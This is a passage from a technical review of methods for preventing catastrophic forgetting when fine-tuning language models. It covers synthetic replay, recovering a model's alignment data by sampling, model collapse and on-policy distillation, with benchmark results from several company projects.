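With reasoning turned off, Jupiter-N scored 80.96% on IFEval, against 79.85% for the original Nemotron. With reasoning on, both scored 90.20%. Jupiter-N improved by about four points in both modes on IFBench, which tests less familiar constraints. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 94.01%, up from 93.56%. It also completed 52.7% of command-line tasks, compared with 43.6% for the original, and did better on two small Welsh tests.

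Drayson credits replay for the absence of forgetting, but there was no 120-billion-parameter run without it. The closest thing to a controlled test used Nemotron's smallest version, with four billion parameters. These are the scores with reasoning turned on:

| Four-billion-parameter model | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New data without synthetic replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
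| New data with synthetic replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in mathematics. The instruction-following result is uncertain because the difference in IFEval is about two points and Drayson changed settings such as the learning rate between runs. Drayson warns against treating them as a controlled comparison.

Results were less encouraging in a separate series with reasoning turned off. The original model scored 83.7% on IFEval, and a version trained with synthetic replay scored 80.0%. When Drayson added the Welsh chat examples, the score fell to 76.9%, although mathematics scores held steady.

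Drayson added NVIDIA's original conversations to the final mixture because some losses in instruction following remained. Instruction following then improved at full size, which suggests the real data supplied something the synthetic replay had not. But the final model was also 30 times as large, so its size may have helped.

### Thomson

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at Thomson Reuters, which publishes news and legal databases. The team trained two Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, for legal, tax and journalistic work. They first adjusted the values the models expressed, for example on contested political topics, and called the resulting models Snowdon. They then trained Snowdon on 200 billion tokens of text, followed by preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

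The 200 billion tokens consisted of three roughly equal parts: the company's documents, synthetic text based on those documents, and general replay data. The replay data contained web text, mathematics, code, text in several languages and a small amount of instruction-style text. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, selected the replay data without access to Alibaba's original mixture.

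While developing their data recipe on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues compared replay data selected by DatologyAI with public data from Dolmino, the mixture used late in OLMo 2's pretraining. Models trained with DatologyAI's selection scored 5.4 points higher on coding tests, 7.2 higher on PubMedQA, a test of reading biomedical abstracts, and 4.5 higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. DatologyAI contributed to the report and had an interest in the outcome. The comparison shows that the choice of general data can matter, but it doesn't show how either choice compares with no replay, and Chen and colleagues give no instruction-following result for it.

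Chen and colleagues found that general replay was not enough to protect the models during this stage. They also had to average the trained weights with those from before the stage to restore lost abilities. Then, during preference tuning, they added what they call rehearsal data. They built it from another developer's public data, NVIDIA's Nemotron data on mathematics, safety, instruction following, science and languages. Several open-weight models wrote new answers, and another model ranked them. The top answer became the preferred one. The rejected answer was the one from the model in training if it ranked third or lower, and otherwise the runner-up.

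These are some of the scores at each point, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon, large | Thomson, large | Qwen3.6-35B | Snowdon, small | Thomson, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 91.4 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 89.4 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 40.5 |

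The final models kept most of their general ability. The clearest loss was in command-line work. In both sizes, this loss had already appeared in the Snowdon models, before training on the 200 billion tokens of new text, so it can't be a failure of the replay data in that text. The command-line benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the large model's six-point drop amounts to about five tasks.

Instruction following is harder to judge. The large model's IFEval score fell by 1.5 points, but its combined score on IFEval and FollowBench, a test with layered constraints, rose from 85.6% to 91.4%. IFEval checks answers mechanically, while a language model gave each FollowBench answer a single overall rating. The two tests may measure different abilities, or the grading model may have rated Thomson's style more highly.

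These final scores can't show how much replay contributed, because they also reflect weight averaging, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. To isolate replay's effect, Chen and colleagues would have had to repeat the whole sequence without the general text or the rehearsal pairs.

They dropped supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage because it could rapidly damage general abilities, even with a broad mixture that included general replay data. Preference tuning was more robust, and they kept a supervised term within it for tasks with strict answers or formats. This fits the Verilog result, in which the next-token loss on another developer's text did more harm than good. A company that borrows NVIDIA's conversations for Qwen3-8B would probably do better to keep only the prompts and have the original Qwen3-8B answer them.

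## How much of the original data comes back, and where self-generated replay fails

When Qwen3-8B writes conversations from only a user marker, some may closely resemble examples Alibaba trained it on. Nobody outside Alibaba can check, because those examples are private. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues ran the check on OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

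### Matching by meaning

In one experiment, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was given only the markers that start a conversation and open the user's turn, and it generated a million conversations at temperature 1. The 939,000 supervised examples were then searched for the closest match to each conversation.

A common way to compare two texts counts the single-character edits that turn one into the other:

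$$s(A, B) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits that turn } A \text{ into } B}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

By the usual rule, a score above 0.9 means that the model has memorized the text. Almost none of the first batch of 100,000 samples scored that high, but the rule can miss close copies. One sample is a multiple-choice question on the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$, with five options. The training set contains the same question with the same right answer, nearly the same working and four different wrong options, yet the pair scores only 0.70.

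Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. They measured the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 when the directions are the same. The arithmetic question scores 0.986. After reading random pairs at different scores, they set the threshold for a match at 0.95. By their conservative estimate, string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data the model gives back.

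A match by this standard can still differ in its facts. In one sample that scores 0.95, Emily was 54 inches tall last year and grew four inches more than her brother. In the training example, she was 55 inches tall and has a sister instead, so the answer is different. This hardly matters for replay, since a problem with new numbers is as useful as the original, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether someone's text has been copied.

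Most samples do not match any training example. In a comparison of 1,000 samples each, the mean best score was 0.892 with the chat markers and 0.857 with only the token that separates documents, both below the threshold for a match. Even loosely related texts score high. For example, a question about the musical that "September Song" comes from scores 0.75 against an example about a different song from a different musical. The chat markers bring samples closer to the alignment data, but a typical sample only resembles a training example and does not copy it.

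Models reproduce some examples much more readily than others. Barbero and colleagues found closer matches for examples that resembled text from earlier training phases and for problems that appeared in many versions in the training set. More sampling never reduces coverage, but it may increase it slowly. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined passages that the six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo could complete word for word from their openings. After several hundred billion tokens of sampling, the model had produced only 35% of them unprompted.

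It is odd that user messages come back at all, since developers usually mask them during supervised fine-tuning. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, a training step on answer $A$ alone changes the log-probability of its question $Q$ by about

$$\eta \; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(A \mid Q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(Q).$$

One gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more probable, and the other is the direction that makes the question more probable. If they point roughly the same way, the product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more likely.

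### Training on what comes back

Resemblance to the original data doesn't guarantee that extracted data will work as well. To test this, the researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted samples, which they had first filtered and processed with Google's Gemini 2.5. They compared the result with their own training run on the original supervised set. Scores are in percent:

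| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| MATH | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| MMLU | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |

The extracted data did about as well or better on six of the eight tests. By far the largest loss was in instruction following, the ability the company most wants to protect. Barbero and colleagues suspect their samples contained too few instructions of the kind IFEval checks, and suggest adding some curated examples. The extracted set was also smaller, at 850 million tokens against 1.3 billion, because the filtered samples were shorter.

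Replay is easier than this because the company's model already follows instructions and only has to keep doing so. But if the samples rarely contain a word limit, replaying them will do little to help the model keep following word limits.

Models can also reproduce their reinforcement-learning data. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5 on public problems. When prompted with the opening of its template, it generated a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, and some of the questions matched training problems word for word. This surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning rewards answers and doesn't explicitly train the model to predict questions. Yet the probability of some training questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during reinforcement learning.

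The researchers then trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 57,000 of these problems by reinforcement learning, sampled 100,000 new problems from the trained model, and used Gemini to discard any that were invalid, incomplete or wrong. A second copy of the base model, trained on 57,000 of the remaining problems, performed comparably to the first on four mathematics benchmarks. The experiment didn't include a run on unrelated public problems, so it doesn't show that recovering these particular ones mattered. Sampling also can't recover a reward model that judges tone.

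### Who may use recovered data

Ding and Wang end their paper by claiming that their method is "unable to extract exact training data" and so raises no concern about copying proprietary material. They prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a bare user marker, much as Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2, but they had no copy of Meta's data to compare with its output. The OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero results make such a blanket claim hard to defend. It may still be true of most samples, given how few of OLMo 2's passed the string test.

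Close paraphrases of training data, like exact copies, can raise copyright questions. Barbero and colleagues make no legal claims, and they decline to say whether a model "contains" its training data. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that reusing training text that a model has leaked could violate privacy or copyright, especially if someone shares the resulting dataset. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the privacy risk by getting ChatGPT to output personal details of dozens of people.

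It is unsettled who, if anyone, holds rights in a recovered example. Candidates include the model's developer, the person who wrote the prompt, and the company whose model wrote the answer. A permissive license on the weights, such as the Apache license on OLMo 2, doesn't settle this, because a developer can't license rights that belong to someone else. Licenses and terms of service may also restrict how people use a model's output.

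Training Qwen3-8B privately on its own samples is presumably less risky than publishing those samples or training a different model on them, because the text goes back into a model that could already produce it, though this is a judgement about risk rather than a legal rule. A company that wants to share its replay set should at least screen it for personal data and long verbatim passages, and check the model's license.

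### A model's own samples still change it

Training on self-generated samples does some damage, whatever they contain. In Thinking Machines' company assistant, self-generated replay prevented most of the loss in instruction following, but not all of it. Training on 70% documents and 30% chat answered by Qwen3-8B itself left IFEval at 79%, compared with 85% originally and 45% after training on documents alone. Accuracy on company questions was 36%, compared with 43% for documents alone. No proportion of chat, including 100%, preserved the original IFEval score.

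To isolate the cause, the researchers sampled answers to public chat prompts from the larger Qwen3-32B at temperature 1, then fine-tuned the same model on the unedited answers. The training data matched the model's own distribution exactly, so there was nothing new to learn. The IFEval score still fell at any learning rate high enough to be practical. Lowering the rate during training stopped the decline but did not restore the score.

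Thinking Machines suggests the cause is sampling noise in each batch. In an example with three possible tokens, ten sampled replies match the original proportions of 50%, 40% and 10% only about one time in ten. Training on any other split moves the model slightly away from its original probabilities.

The pushes cancel on average, but the model still wanders, and a simple calculation shows how far. Let $p$ be the original probability of a bullet, $q_t$ the trained model's probability after $t$ batches, $f_t$ the share of bullets among the $n$ relevant replies in the next batch, and $\eta$ the fraction of the gap that one batch closes:

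$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(f_t - q_t), \qquad \text{typical distance from } p \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta\,p(1-p)}{2n}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the typical distance is about 11 percentage points if each batch has one relevant reply and 1.4 points if it has 64. In a long answer, the same context almost never occurs twice, so the effective $n$ is often small. Once the model has changed, its saved samples are no longer on-policy, so small deviations can compound over a long reply.

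Smaller learning rates and larger batches reduce the noise, but replay with a KL loss is a better remedy. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) describes a version that stores only prompts. A frozen copy of the model generates the replies, and the model in training learns to match the copy's token probabilities on those replies. On-policy distillation goes further and scores text generated by the model in training.

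Some evidence points the other way. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their own unchecked solutions to about 10,000 programming problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. But they deliberately reshaped this model's predictions by sampling at a temperature of 1.6 and cutting off unlikely tokens, so the samples didn't follow its own distribution.

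On other tasks, the two 30-billion-parameter models changed little, but some smaller ones got worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on a mathematics competition, often because it wrote a block of code where the question required a number. Zhang and colleagues did not test the models on IFEval, which measures this kind of failure. A replay set that covers only one kind of request can teach a model to answer everything in one format.

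### Rare behavior

Random samples mostly contain common requests. If a behavior appears with probability $p$ in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For a behavior that appears once in 100,000 samples, a replay set of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of including it, and a set of 100,000 has a 63% chance. A single example may not protect the behavior, so the table also gives the draws needed for more. The costs use the earlier estimate of $12 per 100,000 samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

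| Examples wanted | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Cost of generating them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | $36 |
| 10 | 1.57 million | $190 |
| 100 | 11.7 million | $1,400 |

The company could afford any of these, but somebody has to recognize the hundred useful examples among nearly 12 million, and replaying the whole set would leave them heavily outnumbered again.

Writing prompts that call for a behavior is much more efficient than waiting for the model to generate them. An assistant might refuse every request to help forge a contract, yet almost never produce such a request when it writes the user's side. Given 50 such requests, it would produce 50 refusals. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) studies this approach, choosing the tasks to protect before the model generates any replay, so the method only covers behavior that somebody thought to list.

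The company can at least estimate how much of the data is still missing. Nasr and colleagues did this for memorized text with the Good–Turing method, which in its simplest form divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of samples. If 10,000 samples include 400 that are each the only one of their kind, about 4% of further samples would be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate depends on how finely one sorts the samples into kinds. In the memorization study, forecasts from too little data consistently underestimated how much more memorized text would turn up.

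All of this assumes that the samples are independent, but a common software setting can make them dependent. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a program widely used to run language models. For every possible next token $v$ with probability $p_v$, vLLM draws a random number $q_v$ and picks the token with the largest $p_v / q_v$. If a user sets one seed (the number that starts the random generator) for a whole batch, every request gets the same $q_v$ at each step. The outputs for different prompts then share phrases, and identical prompts produce identical texts.

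A bare user marker gives the model the same prompt every time, so a company that set one seed for reproducibility could generate a large replay set with very few distinct conversations. Something similar seems to have happened in a published experiment that sent 64 empty prompts at a time. In one iteration of its released data, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Counting duplicates would reveal the problem, and giving every request its own seed solves it.

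### Errors and variety over repeated rounds

Replay preserves the original model's mistakes along with its skills. If Qwen3-8B sometimes miscounts words, its sampled replies will contain the same miscounts. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own generations can lower its performance, and that filtering helps. The model writes several solutions to each problem, checks them, and trains only on those that pass. This makes sense for mathematics or word counts, which have definite answers to check. For tone or refusals, such a filter would mainly reinforce the model's own preferences.

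The mistakes can grow if the company updates its assistant every quarter and draws each replay set from the latest version. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the process with a die. If ten rolls of a fair die include no 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Ten rolls miss at least one face 73% of the time. Language models behave similarly, and researchers call the result model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare outputs disappear, from a late one, in which little variety remains.

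Liu and Han measured how fast variety declines when models train on their own output, using eight base models with one to four billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 text fragments, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on those alone. When every round reused the same shared random seed, variety collapsed. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the proportion of unique four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds. Training raised the probability of the tokens sampled with that seed, and reusing the seed made the model likely to sample them again.

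With a separate seed for each request, five of the eight models changed only slowly. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, although almost every four-word sequence was still unique. Two of them, both small Qwen models, drifted into word lists and switched languages. A company that monitored only the variety of its samples would have missed the incoherence, so it should also read some of them. Most of these runs were not repeated, and none used an instruction-tuned model or included any real text.

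Real text appears to help, but researchers disagree about how much. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), analyzed repeated training in linear regression. If each round's synthetic data replaces the previous data, the test error keeps growing, at a rate per round proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $d$ the number of input variables and $T$ the number of examples per round. If the synthetic data joins the real data instead, the error soon levels off. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists similar theoretical results for several other simple classes of model.

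Later reviews are more cautious. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the regression result may not hold for modern language models, and cites an analysis in which even a small constant share of synthetic data does lasting harm. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), mixed training is safe only while the synthetic share is below a limit that depends on the task. No one has published such a limit for replaying an assistant's conversations.

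The company has no real alignment data to mix in, but it can avoid the loop altogether by keeping the original Qwen3-8B and generating every replay set from it, no matter how many times the assistant has been updated. The original model can't supply what the assistant learned in earlier updates, but the company still has those handbooks and can replay the real text. Huang and colleagues' method lacks this safeguard because the latest model rewrites the answers before each new task. The method worked well over five tasks, but that is too few to rule out a slow decline.

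### A model with no room left

Replay can only work if the model has room for new material alongside the old. Marek and colleagues estimate that current language models can store two to four bits per parameter. Compute-optimal training uses 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but developers train small models on far more, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter in the most extreme cases, because small models are cheaper to run.

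To test whether a model can learn a new language under self-generated replay without losing its old one, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text to protect their English. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. The other had six million parameters, enough to store roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes of information, and had been pretrained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. It could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, and adjusting the strength of the penalty changed only the balance between the two.

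In a wider comparison of model sizes and training lengths, replay affected forgetting more than model size did. A strong penalty eliminated most forgetting, though larger models still forgot somewhat less at the same starting loss.

These were tiny base models, and nobody has shown that an assistant with eight billion parameters reaches the same limit. A rough calculation suggests that the limit would not be much of a problem for the company. At two bits per parameter, Qwen3-8B could store 16 billion bits. If the handbooks contain ten million tokens and each token carries three bits of new information, storing them would take 30 million bits, or about 0.2% of the model's capacity. Even if the model were already full, it would lose very little of what it had stored, although the company couldn't choose what.

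The company can check for a capacity problem by training with several values of the replay weight $\lambda$. If a high value stops the model from learning the handbooks, a low value lets it forget, and no value in between works acceptably for both, more replay data is unlikely to help. The remedy is then a larger model, or one of the same size pretrained on less text. The company could also leave documents that staff rarely ask about out of training and use a search system to add relevant passages from them to the prompt.

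## Using the original model as a teacher

The company generates its replay texts before training starts, and they go out of date as soon as the model changes. On-policy distillation avoids this by using answers that the damaged model, called the student, writes during the repair. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, computes its own probability for each token in those answers, and training moves the student towards those probabilities.

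The company needs only the original weights and a set of prompts. The teacher's probabilities replace example answers, preference pairs, graders and a reward model. Thinking Machines point out that any instruction-tuned open-weight model can serve as a reward model in this way, if one can compute the probabilities it assigns to a given text. A chat API that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities.

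### Scoring an answer token by token

The standard loss is the reverse KL, summed over the tokens of the student's own answers:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $D$, $y$ is the student's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model. In the version that Thinking Machines used, each training step has four parts:

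1. The student answers a batch of 64 prompts, four times each.
2. The software records the probability that the student gave each token it wrote.
3. The teacher processes the same answers in a single pass, which yields its own probability for each token.
4. Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and those with a negative reward less so.

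The updated student generates the next batch of answers, so the data stays on-policy. Each token gets its own score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole answer. The student therefore doesn't have to finish its answers, and the teacher never has to write any, which keeps the compute low.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France as a bullet point, and the damaged model replies "The capital is Paris." With invented probabilities, the rewards might be:

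| Token | Damaged model | Original model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| "capital" | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| "is" | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| "Paris" | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| "." | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

Almost the whole penalty falls on the first word. After "The", both models would continue the reply in much the same way, so the other tokens have rewards near zero. In a real example from Thinking Machines, a small Qwen3 model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A much larger teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier text.

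### Behavior that has become rare

The student can only earn rewards for tokens it writes, which makes rare behavior slow to recover. If $Q(i)$ is the student's probability for token $i$ and $P(i)$ the original model's, the reverse KL changes the token's raw score, on average, in proportion to

$$Q(i)\left[\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\right].$$

The factor $Q(i)$ at the front is the difficulty. For the earlier example of a reply's first token, the changes are:

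| Next token | Original model | Damaged model | Change from reverse KL | Change from an equal mix of both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-" (opens a bullet) | 0.50 | 0.01 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.30 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

The student has lost the bullet, but training boosts it less than "Sure", which already had the right probability. A bullet earns a very high reward, but the student writes one only once in a hundred replies. If its probability had fallen to one in 10,000, the boost would be about one-fiftieth as large. With 256 replies per batch, a bullet would then appear in about one batch in forty, even if every prompt called for one.

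One remedy is to add the forward KL at the same positions, as in the last column, which requires the teacher's probabilities for several possible tokens, not just the one the student wrote. Another is to start with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, with a small Qwen3 base model as the student and a larger Qwen3 assistant as the teacher. Fine-tuning on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before distillation led to higher mathematics scores than distillation alone, and the advantage lasted throughout training. For the company, mixing self-generated chat into the document training probably serves the same purpose.

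### The company assistant repaired

Before trying distillation, Thinking Machines had replayed Qwen3-8B's own answers to prompts from the public Tülu 3 set. These worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, but no mixing ratio kept the original IFEval score. When only a LoRA adapter was trained, the model learned less about the company and still forgot.

They then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the model trained on 70% documents and 30% chat, using Tülu 3 prompts and no company documents.

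| Model | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

Distillation regained four of the six lost points on IFEval. It also raised the score on company questions by five points, although the teacher answers only 18% of them correctly. Thinking Machines attribute this gain to transfer between chat ability and knowledge. The model had probably stored more of the documents than it could use in its answers, much like the models in Zheng and colleagues' recovery experiment.

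The result is encouraging, but the repair was small. Distillation gained four points, which is not far above IFEval's sampling error. It started from the model at 79%, where replayed chat had already prevented most of the damage. There is no result for distilling the model trained on documents alone, which scored 45%.

In a mathematics experiment from the same post, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, without any grader. In a variant, the copy trained on a single problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers per step, and still came close to the teacher's score on a competition test. So repairing a single skill may require very few prompts.

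Whenever its handbooks change, the company could train on the new documents and then distill again to recover the assistant's behavior. Thinking Machines proposes alternating in this way but reports only one round.

### A repair that used only mathematics and multiple-choice questions

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gnani.AI, which builds models for Indian languages, repaired an assistant damaged by reinforcement learning. To improve open-ended answers, which a program can't grade, the team trained a second model to score them and then optimized the assistant for those scores. Coding improved by 13.2 points and MMLU-Pro by 8.8, but the assistant lost some useful behaviors.

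When asked to find an answer in a passage, the earlier version copied only the relevant words. The new version put them in a full sentence, and its scores fell by 24 to 38 points because the tests measure overlap with a short answer. The translation problem was more serious. For translations into English, the share of output in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language text instead of translating it.

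The researchers used the earlier version as the teacher and trained the student with an equal mix of forward and reverse KL divergence over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. Distillation recovered 81% of the lost performance across the six benchmarks where scores had fallen, and between 74% and 99% on the passage questions. The student kept the whole gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics. Averaging the weights of the two versions takes much less compute, but it recovered only about half as much on the passage questions.

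The 29,988 prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no translation, code or passages to search. A habit such as wrapping every answer in a sentence shows up on many kinds of prompt, so correcting it on multiple-choice questions can correct it elsewhere. This makes repair easier for anyone who doesn't know what the original alignment data covered.

The same spillover changed behavior that needed no repair. Scores fell by 2.6 points on IFEval, 1.9 on a translated version of it, and 4.8 on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages, even though the prompts included mathematics in those languages. On some tasks, the model also gave unfinished or empty answers more often.

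The conditions were favorable because the teacher was the company's own previous checkpoint and the student had diverged from it over only 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A model trained on millions of tokens of documents may have changed much more.

### Shopping and video recommendations

Two Chinese companies have used distillation after much heavier training. Ye, Chen and colleagues (*Pailitao-MMSearch*, 2026) built a product-search model for Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao by training Qwen3 on 800 million examples of products and shopping behavior. They say they used distillation because Qwen3's original training data was "proprietary and inaccessible". Qwen3 is also an Alibaba model, so training data can be unavailable even within one corporate group.

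Their distillation stage used two million examples. To protect the new skills, they kept training on the shopping tasks at the same time:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mu \, L_{\text{distill}},$$

where $L_{\text{distill}}$ is the reverse KL on general prompts and $\mu$ sets its weight. The language tests used the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Test | Original | After shopping data | After distillation |
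|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 54.5 | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 55.2 | 16.2 | 32.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 44.6 | 39.2 | 38.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 42.6 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| INCLUDE (multilingual knowledge) | 34.4 | 29.5 | 29.0 |

Distillation recovered about half of the loss in instruction following and two fifths of the loss in mathematics, but very little of the loss in knowledge. These figures don't measure distillation alone, because the model in the last column is an equal average of the weights before and after distillation. The original scores come from Qwen's own report rather than a new test.

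*OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar project at the video company Kuaishou, which trained Qwen3-8B to recommend videos, advertisements and products. Kuaishou then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on 200,000 general questions. With thinking mode on, the IFEval score fell from 85.8% to 61.7% after the recommendation training, and distillation raised it to 76.5%. The score on a mathematics competition fell from 79.2% to 51.0%, then rose to 71.3%.

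The Kuaishou team had also given its model new tokens for individual videos and products, which the original Qwen3-8B couldn't score because it didn't have them. The same problem could affect anyone who extends a model's vocabulary. Discarding every answer that contained a new token would have removed the only penalty for using these tokens in ordinary conversation, and the model could then have produced more and more of them until training collapsed. The team instead ended the answer at such a token and gave it a very large penalty, capped to keep training stable.

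The next stage, reinforcement learning on recommendations, partly undid the repair. With thinking mode off, IFEval fell again, from 76.9% to 71.0%, even though the training penalized movement away from the distilled model. A company that plans further training should therefore do the distillation last, or repeat it afterward.

### Two teachers

A repair may also undo some of the specialist training. To prevent this, developers can use two teachers. The original model scores answers to general prompts, and a frozen copy of the specialized model scores answers to specialist ones. Established versions of this method assume that the prompts match the teachers' training data. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and uses 10,000 prompts from NVIDIA's public Nemotron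 data instead.

CaMOPD modifies the ordinary method to address two weaknesses. When a batch mixed general and specialist prompts, the two sets of corrections usually pointed in opposing directions and partly cancelled. Answers that needed little correction also diluted the signal from those that needed a lot. CaMOPD makes three updates on general prompts for every one on specialist prompts, and doubles the weight of the general corrections. It keeps only the answers with the largest gaps between student and teacher, enough to cover 80% of the total gap.

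They tested it on a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters that they had trained for role-play, and on II-Medical-8B, a medical reasoning model that another developer had made from Qwen3-8B. These are averages over nine general benchmarks:

| Specialist model | Original | Specialized | Ordinary two-teacher distillation | CaMOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53.4 | 30.9 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Medical | 53.4 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 45.8 |

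Role-play scores ended above those of the specialized model, and medical scores stayed level. The new method recovered about 80% of the lost general performance in the role-play case and 40% in the medical case.

The paper's breakdown suggests that opposing corrections were not the main problem in role-play. Mixed batches with three general prompts for every specialist one reached 46.1. Separating the updates added 0.4 points, giving the general corrections extra weight added another 0.7, and dropping the answers with small gaps added another 1.9. Separation helped more in the medical case, where it added 1.4 points. A company that wants a simple recipe could start by filling most of each batch with general prompts.

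Instruction following recovered very unevenly across all these projects:

| Project | Original IFEval | Before distillation | After distillation | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, company assistant | 85 | 79 | 83 | 67% |
| *OpenOneRec Technical Report*, thinking on | 85.8 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 62% |
| Ye and colleagues, shopping | 54.5 | 39.4 | 47.3 | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, role-play, CaMOPD | 83.2 | 67.7 | 80.4 | 82% |
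| Chen and colleagues, medical, CaMOPD | 84.7 | 49.0 | 59.9 | 31% |

The medical model is the closest match to an assistant trained on documents alone, since both started as Qwen3-8B and lost 35 to 40 points. Ordinary two-teacher distillation left the medical model's score at 48.1%, no better than before, and even CaMOPD recovered less than a third of the loss. The result comes from one model, but it is a good reason not to rely on distillation to repair a badly damaged assistant.

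### Long answers

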